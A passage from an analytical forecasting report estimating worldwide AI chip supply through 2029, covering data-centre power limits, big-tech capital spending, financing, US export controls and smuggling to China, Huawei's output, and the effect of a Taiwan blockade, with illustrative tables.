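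If the pause has a 30% chance of lasting that long and half of the blocked chips would run elsewhere (both numbers are invented), the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × 4%, or 0.6% of the chips running worldwide. The forecast for chips sold should change even less. A forecast for Texas alone should change a lot, because the state had only about 3.4 GW of data centres operating, according to a Cushman & Wakefield estimate in Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, an advocacy newsletter.

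Estimating the chance of a long pause requires a political judgement. Texas also stopped issuing environmental permits to data centres in September and resumed in mid-November, but by 28 November The National Law Review had found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners meet to discuss them on 17 December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has pledged to impose her own moratorium when she takes office. A forecaster who put the chance of a long pause at 30% in August should probably have a higher estimate by December.

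For a 2029 forecast, the delay to ERCOT's Batch Zero study may matter more than the 17 sites. ERCOT was due to finish the study in April 2027 but has said it will miss that date. It has provisionally placed 128 GW of projects in the group whose connections depend on the study. If a tenth of that capacity gets built, it would run about 26 million H100e at 0.5 kW each, and every month of delay could push some of it past the end of 2029.

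### What happens to chips without power

If new AI hardware needed 0.5 kW per H100e and the world were 5 GW short of the power to run it in 2028, 10 million H100e would have no electricity. The effect on the forecast would depend on how the owners respond and on what the forecasting question counts.

| Response | Change in chips sold (million H100e) | Change in chips in existence | Change in chips running |
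|---|---|---|---|
| Store the new chips | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Send them to a country with spare power | 0 | 0 | 0, once installed |
| Retire old H100s to make room | 0 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Order fewer chips | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Retiring old chips can free power for new ones. An H100 in a data centre uses at least 1.53 kW, so switching off 3.3 million of them frees the whole 5 GW, and the new chips then do three times the work of those they replaced. A power shortage would therefore raise the retirement rate, although refitting old buildings takes time. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, so a hall designed for older racks may lack the cooling for new ones.

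Moving abroad is already possible on a large scale. Epoch AI's June table shows a site in Malaysia reaching 490,000 H100e in October 2026 and the one in the United Arab Emirates reaching 2 million at the start of 2028. These sites also take time to build, so they help most with shortages that buyers can foresee.

A short wait for power probably won't make buyers cancel. Epoch AI's cost model puts servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If the equipment lasts five years, six idle months waste a tenth of its life, or about $2.6 billion. That loss helps explain why companies accept the extra turbines that on-site gas requires. But a buyer who gives up a place in the queue during a chip shortage may wait longer than six months for another. Once buyers expect to wait longer for power than for chips, ordering early makes little sense and sales should start to fall. TSMC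 checks on its customers' data centres, so its factory plans would also reflect the delays.

Nobody publishes a count of idle chips, and Epoch AI's site data can't supply one. The data covered an estimated 46% of the world's running AI compute in December 2026, but that world total assumes that chips start running three months after sale. If the delay had grown to six months, the total would still include chips sold three to six months earlier, even though they were idle.

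## Reading capital spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft report every quarter how much they spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Converting this capital spending (capex) into hardware takes one line:

H100e bought = capex × share for AI × share of that for chips ÷ price per H100e

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to the analyst newsletter *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In October, their guidance (their own published forecasts) for the whole year totaled $720–740 billion.

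### Filling in the formula

None of the four companies publishes an exact figure for AI spending. Amazon's capex also covers warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or 65%. If all of that division's spending and 90% of the other three companies' spending went to AI, AI would account for about 82% of the four companies' combined spending. The cloud division also buys ordinary servers, so rounding down to 80% is reasonable, though the figure remains a judgement.

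The share for chips is easier to estimate. Alphabet, Google's parent, said that 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking and 35% on data centres. Epoch AI's cost model of a site with 1 GW of computing equipment has a similar split, 68% to 32%. Servers contain other parts besides AI chips, so the chips' share is smaller. The site would hold about 556,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if each used 1,800 watts. At $37,500 per chip, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, they would cost $21 billion, or 55% of the site's total cost.

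A forecaster can divide by any of three prices, as long as the dollars on top cover the same things:

| What the dollars cover | Billion dollars per GW | Dollars per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 21 | 15,000 |
| Servers and networking | 26 | 18,700 |
| The whole data centre | 38 | 27,400 |

Multiplying capex by the 55% share for chips and then dividing by $27,400 would subtract the cost of the building twice, making the count 45% too low.

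The $15,000 figure fits the sales data. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for spending on AI chips add up to about $196 billion for 2025, and dividing by that year's 13 million H100e gives $15,100 per H100e. The two calculations share some price estimates, so this mainly checks the arithmetic.

For 2026, the formula gives chip spending of $730 billion × 0.8 × 0.55, or about $321 billion. The resulting supply forecast depends heavily on how much more computing a dollar buys than in 2025.

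| Computing per dollar, compared with 2025 | Dollars per H100e | Million H100e bought by the four |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15,000 | 21 |
| 30% more | 11,500 | 28 |
| 45% more | 10,300 | 31 |

In the baseline, 32.5 million H100e are sold worldwide in 2026. If the four companies buy about two-thirds of that, they buy 22 million, which matches the top row. At the same share, the middle row would imply world sales of about 42 million.

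Epoch AI's long-run figures favour the lower rows. It found that performance per dollar had grown 49% a year since 2023, or 45% without adjusting for inflation. But the growth came in jumps. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced older ones. With Rubin arriving late in 2026, a year with little improvement is plausible. (Epoch AI's measure also isn't limited to 8-bit arithmetic, so it doesn't convert exactly into H100e.)

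The guidance leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about 29% of the year's total. If chips enter use three months after purchase, roughly 6 million of the 21 million H100e in the top row wouldn't be running at the end of December. Companies also pay for much of the construction of buildings before the chips arrive, so a company that is expanding quickly may spend less than 55% of this year's budget on chips.

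The four companies' capex also leaves out Oracle, smaller cloud companies and Chinese buyers. It may exclude some of Google's own chips too, because Alphabet builds up inventory for the TPU systems it sells, and inventory isn't capex.

### When more money buys few extra chips

Suppose, for illustration, that spending on chips rises 50% in a year when factories can raise output by only 20%. Buyers bid against one another, and prices rise 25%:

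1.25 × 1.20 = 1.50

In dollars, spending rises from $200 billion to $300 billion, and the price per H100e rises from $15,000 to $18,750. Buyers get 16 million H100e, up from 13.3 million. A forecaster who held the price fixed would have predicted 20 million.

How the extra money splits between prices and output depends on how readily suppliers can expand:

output multiple = spending multiple^(e ÷ (1 + e))

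Here e is the percentage by which output rises when prices rise 1%, about 0.8 in the example. Over a few quarters in which every factory is full, e might be 0.2, and 50% more spending would then buy 7% more chips. Over several years e might be 3, and the same increase in spending would buy 36% more.

Memory prices in 2026 suggest that the short-run figure is low. SK Hynix's revenue quadrupled and its margin was 80%, which implies that its costs rose from 53% of the previous year's revenue to at least 80%, or by about half. If the cost per unit stayed the same, output also rose by about half, and average prices rose to more than two and a half times their earlier level. That average includes ordinary memory, and HBM prices probably rose less.

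Memory prices account for only part of chip prices. HBM makes up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and components made up roughly a quarter of what buyers paid for AI chips in 2025. Doubling the price of HBM would therefore add about 17% to the price of a chip if designers passed on only the extra cost. HBM's share of component costs was 52% in early 2024, but the increase isn't good evidence of higher memory prices, because newer chips also carry more memory.

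Rental prices support the same conclusion. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% during 2026.

Price rises can also distort the count of chips sold. If Nvidia's actual prices rose 25% and Epoch AI did not update its price estimate, its chip count would be 25% too high. Supply estimates based on capex and on the sales database would then agree, but both would be too high.

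### What 2027 budgets imply

By the end of October, none of the four had given a figure for 2027, though Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Fortune (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects more than $1.1 trillion, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) gives a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion.

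Spending would grow 37–59%, from $730 billion to between $1 trillion and $1.163 trillion, or a little less if the banks' figures also include Oracle. If a dollar buys 49% more computing than in 2026, chip purchases grow 2.0x to 2.4x. That is below the constant baseline's 2.5x and close to the slowing baseline's 2.2x for 2027. Rubin could raise the 49% gain, while another year of shortage could cancel much of it.

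### Finance as a limit

Companies can pay for data centres from operating cash flow, the cash their business brings in before investment, or they can raise money from outside. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capital spending (capex) with operating cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Capex had grown about 70% a year since 2023 and operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Different starting dates put the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter.

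Capex seems to have overtaken operating cash flow slightly early. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that the five companies' combined capex began to exceed their operating cash flow by the second quarter. Epoch AI's trend had Alphabet's capex passing its operating cash flow in early 2027, but The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports shortfalls of $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $9.1 billion in the third. A fine and the TPU inventory increased the third-quarter shortfall, so it overstates the effect of capex. Over the previous twelve months, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft still had $62 billion left after capex, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

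Once capex exceeds cash flow, the need for outside money grows quickly. If capex grows 70% a year and cash flow grows 23%, the ratio of capex to cash flow rises 38% a year, since 1.70 ÷ 1.23 is about 1.38. Outside money would have to cover 28% of capex one year after the two are equal, and almost half after two years.

Companies have been raising money on that scale. FactSet (2026) found that new debt at the five companies rose from 9% of capex in their 2024 financial years to 32% in the year to mid-2026. Alphabet also raised $84.75 billion by selling shares in June. In the third quarter it raised another $28.7 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

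AI developers have far less cash than these companies, so their purchases depend on lenders trusting their future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic gained access to more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company created for the deal, which buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers most of the losses that remain on $30 billion of the debt after any sale of the racks. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of this protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected debt, which also has lower priority for repayment.

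Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced its $50 billion building programme in November 2025, and Epoch AI has since identified nearly that much debt connected with the programme. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, takes the opposite view that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. Both could be true, because smaller cloud companies may struggle to borrow on the terms that Anthropic can get with Broadcom's and Google's support. That support also leaves lenders relying on companies whose own sales depend on the boom.

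### Revenue or borrowed time

The case for continued spending is that customers are paying for the capacity. Google's third-quarter cloud revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and the division's operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. Microsoft's Azure grew 48%. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May.

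Sceptics look at the businesses that fund capital spending. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet's advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters and Amazon's online stores grew only 2%. AI features in Google's search engine have also made it less profitable. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of its market value in a day as investors reacted to the results.

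Some of the cloud revenue is also less secure than it looks. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, much of it with cloud companies that count the payments as sales. Those sales too depend on investors, to the extent that AI developers pay with money they have raised.

A cut in 2027 looks unlikely given what the companies have told investors. The risk of a cut is higher in 2028, when sustaining growth near 70% would require far more outside money.

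### What a funding contraction would do

Take an invented case in which lenders pull back at the start of 2027. Buyers honour their orders for that year, then spend 40% less on chips in 2028 and keep spending at the lower level in 2029. A dollar buys 40% more computing each year. Before subtracting retirements, cumulative sales compare with the slowing baseline as follows:

| Year-end | Slowing baseline (million H100e) | Funding contraction (million H100e) | Difference |
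|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 124 | 124 | 0 |
| 2028 | 260 | 184 | −29% |
| 2029 | 477 | 268 | −44% |

The change doesn't affect annual sales in the first year, and even in 2028 total sales grow by almost half. The number of chips in use would reflect the change about three months after sales do. This assumes that orders are firm for a full year, though suppliers might let good customers postpone. But some money is already committed well ahead. Lenders expect to pay out about $24 billion for Anthropic's TPUs by summer 2027, in stages as the racks arrive.

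Lower prices would make the fall smaller. Components cost only about a quarter of what buyers pay, so designers could cut prices a lot before they would rather leave factories idle. If prices fell an extra 20% in 2028, the same budget would buy 75 million H100e that year instead of the 60 million in the table.

A closed bond market alone probably wouldn't cause a 40% cut at the largest companies. Bank of America estimates that they will spend $1.163 trillion in 2027 and be about $163 billion short of cash, so their own cash would cover around $1 trillion, still more than they are spending in 2026. A deeper cut would also require their revenue to weaken or their managers to lose confidence in AI. Smaller cloud companies and AI developers would have to cut sooner.

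The terms of new loans should give earlier warning than chip sales. If the unprotected debt in the next deal like Anthropic's carried an interest rate well above 8.5%, or if no investors bought it, that would be a reason to lower the 2028 forecast, even while 2027 deliveries were still rising.

### How much to move on each kind of news

The percentages below are judgements about how much of a newly reported sum will turn into spending within two years. They apply only to money that the forecast doesn't already include.

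| News | Example | Count within two years | Main reason for the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for the current year | Amazon's $220 billion | 95–100% | Late deliveries |
| Contract with committed funding | $34.5 billion for Anthropic's TPUs | 80–90% | Delay or default |
| Purchase obligations | Alphabet's $924 billion | 20–30% | Many years, and not all hardware |
| Announcement | A plan to finance over 20 GW by 2028 | 5–15% | Most of the deals don't exist yet |

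Guidance was too low in 2026. The four companies' total for the year rose about 14% between January and October, although the January figure includes Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft. Wall Street analysts' forecasts were further off, with the average rising from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

Small revisions to capital spending guidance hardly change a forecast of hardware supply. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion in October, which raises the midpoint by $2.5 billion and adds about 73,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the year's baseline sales. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity. That spending has probably moved into 2027, so the cut shouldn't lower a forecast for 2029.

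Alphabet's purchase commitments total $924 billion, over four times its 2026 capex. They cover inventory and technical infrastructure over several years, and Alphabet hasn't published how much is for chips, so applying the formula to the whole sum would give a meaningless number.

Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance 20 GW, and the Anthropic deal, at just over 1 GW, is the first part. Anthropic's $50 billion announcement turned into loans within nine months, so some announcements deserve more than 15%, particularly when the company has named its suppliers and sites.

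### One purchase, several headlines

Suppose Meta buys $10 billion of Nvidia servers and networking. The purchase appears first in reports of Nvidia's orders, then in Nvidia's revenue, and then in Meta's capex. Chips make up about 80% of the cost, so at $15,000 per H100e the purchase adds 0.53 million H100e. A forecaster who counts it again in each report ends up with 1.6 million. This mistake is easy to make because the reports can arrive in different quarters and look like continuing growth.

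Epoch AI's chip counts can include the same spending a fourth time, because the Nvidia and AMD counts come from those companies' revenue. Anthropic's TPUs could appear five times, in the original announcement, the loans, Broadcom's revenue, Google's TPU sales and eventually Anthropic's computing costs.

A forecaster can avoid counting a purchase twice by keeping one entry for it and updating its status as it moves from order to delivery. Confirmation requires evidence that doesn't come from the same spending, such as a company's disclosure of units shipped or satellite images of a finished site. Comparing that evidence with spending also helps separate changes in price from changes in quantity. If spending on chips has risen 50% and independent counts show 20% more computing delivered, the price per H100e has risen 25%.

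## Export controls and disruption in Taiwan

When a government closes a market to AI chips, the industry may make fewer chips, or it may sell the same number to other buyers. Which happens depends mostly on whether factories are already selling everything they can make.

### Fewer chips or different owners

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry can make 40 million H100e a year and Chinese companies want 3 million of them, but a ban then stops those companies from buying.

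| Market | Buyers want, before and after the ban | Sold, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold out | 48, then 45 | 40, then 40 | 0 |
| Nearly balanced | 41, then 38 | 40, then 38 | −2 |
| Weak demand | 36, then 33 | 36, then 33 | −3 |

The loss is the blocked demand minus the demand that was unmet before the ban, and it can't go below zero. In a weak market, sellers would probably cut prices and recover part of the loss.

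Europe 2031 relies on the sold-out case when it argues that attracting data centres to Europe wouldn't raise the world total. The market in late 2026 also looks sold out. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that new US rules on serving Chinese customers would not affect the company's revenue because of its backlog of orders for chips like Rubin. The investment bank Jefferies had estimated that the rules could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue over the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $15,000 per H100e, that is 2.9–4.1 million H100e. Kress had an obvious reason to reassure investors, but even if Nvidia found no other buyers, cumulative world sales by the end of 2027 would be only 2–3% below the baseline.

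Nvidia's H20 sales provide some direct evidence of redirection. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China but about $650 million of them elsewhere. It also released $180 million that it had set aside against losses on unsold H20s, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

The H20 also shows how an export control can lower total computing supply in a sold-out market. Nvidia designed it as a slower chip that met earlier US limits. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is over $80,000 per H100e, while at the 2025 average price of $15,000 the same money would have bought 1.2 million H100e. Spending is only a rough guide to the silicon and memory used, but a rule that leads designers to make weaker chips clearly reduces the world's computing supply.

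### The rules in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips companies may export. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers the H200, equivalent chips and weaker ones. Exporters must certify that the United States has enough supply and that production for China won't divert foundry capacity. Nvidia's inventory made the second condition easier to meet, because the company had roughly 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025 and needed no new wafers for those.

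An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and shipments to China can't exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) also lists a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China. Shipping straight from Taiwan wouldn't avoid the tariff, because BIS still refuses exports from abroad by default, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. The more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

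US approval was not enough for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. The US government allowed ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By May, Nvidia had delivered none because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. China wants its companies to use domestic chips and reportedly worries about hidden vulnerabilities in imported ones.

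Several large internet companies later received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to a Reuters story in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. If all ten approved companies had received 10,000 each, China would have had about an eighth of the H200s that the US licences allowed.

In November, Nvidia stopped these shipments without giving a reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. If that revenue covered all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have sold for only $4,000, so most of them can't be in that quarter's sales. They may largely be the unsold stock from 2025. IRTAFAX's *Nvidia припинила постачання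 AI чипів до Китаю* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, so a forecast built on that guidance needs no further cut if the halt continues.

Releasing the 600,000 chips would add about a third to the compute China had at the end of 2025. It would add less than 2% to world sales in the baseline for 2026, and nothing if other buyers would have bought them anyway.

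BIS extended its controls to rented chips on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to equip a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold is about 760 H100e. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US companies that file monthly reports.

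National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) predicted that the rule would take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November. The new rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, an older system of country tiers. BIS had already said it wouldn't enforce the older rule, so the repeal shouldn't change a forecast.

Chips rented to Chinese customers already count towards the world stock, and they will still count when those customers leave. The number in use might dip while owners look for new customers, but the 30% rise in rental prices during 2026 suggests that they would find them quickly.

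### Chips, memory and machines

Controls on chip-making inputs work more slowly than controls on finished chips. In December 2024, BIS restricted exports to China of HBM and additional chip-making equipment, including some items made outside the United States (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

| Control on | First effect | Delay | Effect on the world total |
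|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Other buyers get them | Weeks to months | Close to zero while chips are sold out |
| Memory | Chinese designers run down their stocks, then make fewer chips | About two years in this case | Close to zero, possibly a small gain |
| Equipment | Chinese factories expand more slowly and use older processes | Three to five years for a new factory | A small loss that grows after 2029 |

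Chinese companies anticipated the memory controls and stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Epoch AI, in a report on Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Anyone who cut their forecast of Chinese output in 2025 because of the controls would have predicted the right effect too early.

The possible gain arises because Nvidia's 2026 chips provide more computing power per gigabyte of HBM than Huawei's, 2.7 times as much by Epoch AI's estimate. As long as memory limits world output, a gigabyte that goes to Nvidia adds more H100e than one that goes to Huawei.

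Equipment controls can reduce the total supply of AI hardware because they stop Chinese factories from making chips that nobody else would have made. ASML's EUV machines are the exception, because other chipmakers would buy the ones China can't. Without EUV, China's leading foundry, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does with the process it uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to be limited to the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process until at least 2030. US senators have proposed making the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions, but a law passed in 2027 would have little effect on chip output before 2030.

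### Smuggled chips

Smuggling changes China's share of chips but not the world total, because Nvidia has already counted the smuggled chips as sold. Adding them to a world forecast based on company sales would count them twice.

Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025 combines two estimates. One starts from chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their typical sales and gives about 700,000. The combined median is closer to the higher estimate because Epoch AI averages random draws from two skewed distributions. The two methods share some cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

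The first estimate depends heavily on allegations about two companies. Public allegations cover about 282,000 H100e in total, and 89% of that comes from cases involving Supermicro, a server maker, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million of servers reached China, out of $2.5 billion allegedly diverted. The detection rate is even less certain. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators have found about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%.

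Customs records provide another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At $18,700 per H100e for servers and networking, the $3.2 billion gap equals about 170,000 H100e, or fewer if importers declared black-market prices. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia do. Trade records can also differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as how each country classifies goods. Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia, so some of these servers may already be counted in the 660,000.

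The November rule might increase smuggling by closing the legal alternative. Epoch AI thinks the ban on H20s had that effect in 2025. But US authorities have since broken up several large smuggling operations, and the new reporting requirements may expose others.

### How much China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100e, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, with an upper bound of 6%. The report breaks down the number of chips by memory source. The H100e column below uses its estimate that an Ascend 950, Huawei's newest chip, is about half as fast as an H100.

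| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Over 40% of the year's output therefore depends on foreign memory, mostly from sources that won't be available in 2027. Extrapolating from the near-doubling in 2026 would be a mistake.

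The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, but the match is weak confirmation because half of Epoch AI's figure comes from a report of Huawei's own plans for the 950PR. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative. It took unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and converted them to gigabytes at $15 each.

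Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI compute that Chinese designers produce. That would put the Chinese total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100e, or 3% of world sales in the baseline.

The forecast for 2028 depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT's HBM production will rise from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provide, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make about 11 million H100e.

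An optimistic calculation for 2030 gives 12–18 million H100e, assuming China's memory factories grow well beyond what analysts expect and devote 30% of their wafers to HBM.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a data centre in Inner Mongolia that houses some of Huawei's chips. The site grew from 19,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2026 to 81,000 in August, when its third AI building opened. It now has 170 MW of IT power, or about 2,100 watts per H100e, compared with roughly 860 watts at Colossus 2.

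Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e and use 351 MW in early 2028, which works out to even more power per H100e. The building due to open that year would need about 3,600 watts per H100e. Newer chips should need less, so one of the inputs may be wrong. Epoch AI estimates power from cooling equipment seen in satellite images, but it bases the number of chips on a reported capacity of 100,000 and a reported occupancy of 76%. The site is better evidence that Huawei's chips are in use than of how many exist.

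### Do controls slow China down?

Supporters of selling China the H200 argue that bans have helped Chinese chip designers by removing their strongest competitor. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies intensified work on their own chips after the 2022 bans, and that US officials came to think limited sales could slow China's push for chip independence. Equipment purchases fit this account. The controls don't cover the machines that the Dutch company Besi makes for bonding chips on top of one another, and Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with about 27% in the first six months of that year. Huawei plans to use stacked processors in its AI chips from 2030 to make up for SMIC's older manufacturing processes.

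Huawei's software might also improve faster, because Chinese AI companies that can't get Nvidia chips have to find and report its faults, much as American companies did for Nvidia.

Chinese companies still seem to want the foreign chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia's. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

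These arguments partly concern different controls. A ban on finished chips raises demand for Huawei's products, while controls on memory and equipment limit how many it can make. Extra customers can't increase Huawei's output while it lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the controls probably reduce China's supply on balance through about 2028. After that, the extra investment and better software could matter more.

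Rising Chinese output won't settle the argument, because both sides expect it. Some other observations would help more:

| Observation | If controls mostly slow China | If they mostly speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2027 output, with the stockpile gone | Falls | Keeps rising on Chinese memory |
| CXMT's HBM production at the end of 2027 | Below the expected 55,000 wafers a month | Well above it |
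| Black-market price of Nvidia chips in China | Stays 1.5–2 times the normal price | Falls while imports stay restricted |
| Huawei's orders if Beijing admits the H200s | Still exceed what it can make | Drop sharply |

The black-market price may be the most useful of these because it changes quickly and reflects what buyers think of the domestic chips. But it could fall simply because smugglers had become more efficient. Beijing's own restrictions also complicate the comparison, since China might have pushed its companies towards domestic chips even without US controls.

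The dispute hardly matters to the world forecast before 2030. Doubling Huawei's 2028 output would add less than 1% to world sales that year under the slowing baseline.

### War or blockade in Taiwan

A long disruption in Taiwan would reduce the total supply of AI chips, because no other country could quickly replace its factories. But chips already in data centres elsewhere would keep running, so the stock in use would grow more slowly rather than collapse.

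The table assumes, for illustration, that 90% of new AI compute depends on Taiwan. It starts from the slowing baseline, with a stock of 470 million H100e at the end of 2029.

| Taiwan's chip exports | Stock at the end of 2029 (million H100e) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for three months in 2028 | 439 | −7% |
| Stop for all of 2028, then return to the baseline | 348 | −26% |
| Stop for good at the start of 2029 | 275 | −42% |
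| Stop for good at the start of 2028 | 152 | −68% |
| Stop for good at the start of 2027 | 88 | −81% |

In the fourth row, the industry would have sold 124 million H100e by the end of 2027. It would then add only 35 million over the next two years, instead of 353 million. About 7 million older chips would reach the end of their five-year lives, though owners would probably keep them running in such a shortage.

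A three-month stop in exports, one of the candidate events for this forecast, is too mild to be a key factor. It sets supply back by only about six weeks of growth, and by less if factories keep working and ship the chips later. A stop of at least a year would be a better choice.

If the 10% annual risk reported from Metaculus persisted, the chance of a Chinese attack or blockade within three years would be 27%. Many such crises would end before they did lasting damage to chip supply. If one in five caused the loss in the fourth row (an invented proportion), the probability of that loss would be about 5%.

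Suppose that without a disruption, the stock has a median of 470 million and a 90% interval from a third of that to three times it. Assume the distribution is lognormal, meaning that errors multiply the estimate instead of adding to it. After a disruption, the median is 152 million, with a 90% interval of a factor of 1.5 either way.

| Forecast for the end of 2029 | No disruption possible | 5% chance of disruption |
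|---|---|---|
| Median | 470 million | 450 million |
| Tenth percentile | 200 million | 174 million |
| Chance of less than 200 million | 10% | 14% |

The median falls 4%, while the tenth percentile, the level that the stock has a 90% chance of exceeding, falls 13%. The median moves so little because it depends on how many outcomes lie below it, and hardly at all on how far below they are. Nearly all the disrupted outcomes fall in the lower half, so the new median m satisfies

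0.05 + 0.95 × P(stock below m | no disruption) = 0.5

The conditional probability is 0.474, so the new median is the 47.4th percentile of the old forecast. The median would be the same even if the war destroyed every chip in the world. However, 5% is a large addition to the lower tail, and nearly a third of the outcomes below 200 million now involve a disruption in Taiwan.

The probability of a permanent loss affects the median more than its severity does. If half of all attacks and blockades caused a permanent loss, the chance of one would be about 14% and the median would fall to 412 million. If the annual risk of an attack or blockade were 3% and one in five still caused a permanent loss, the chance would be under 2% and the median would fall by about 1%.

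## Combining the factors in one model

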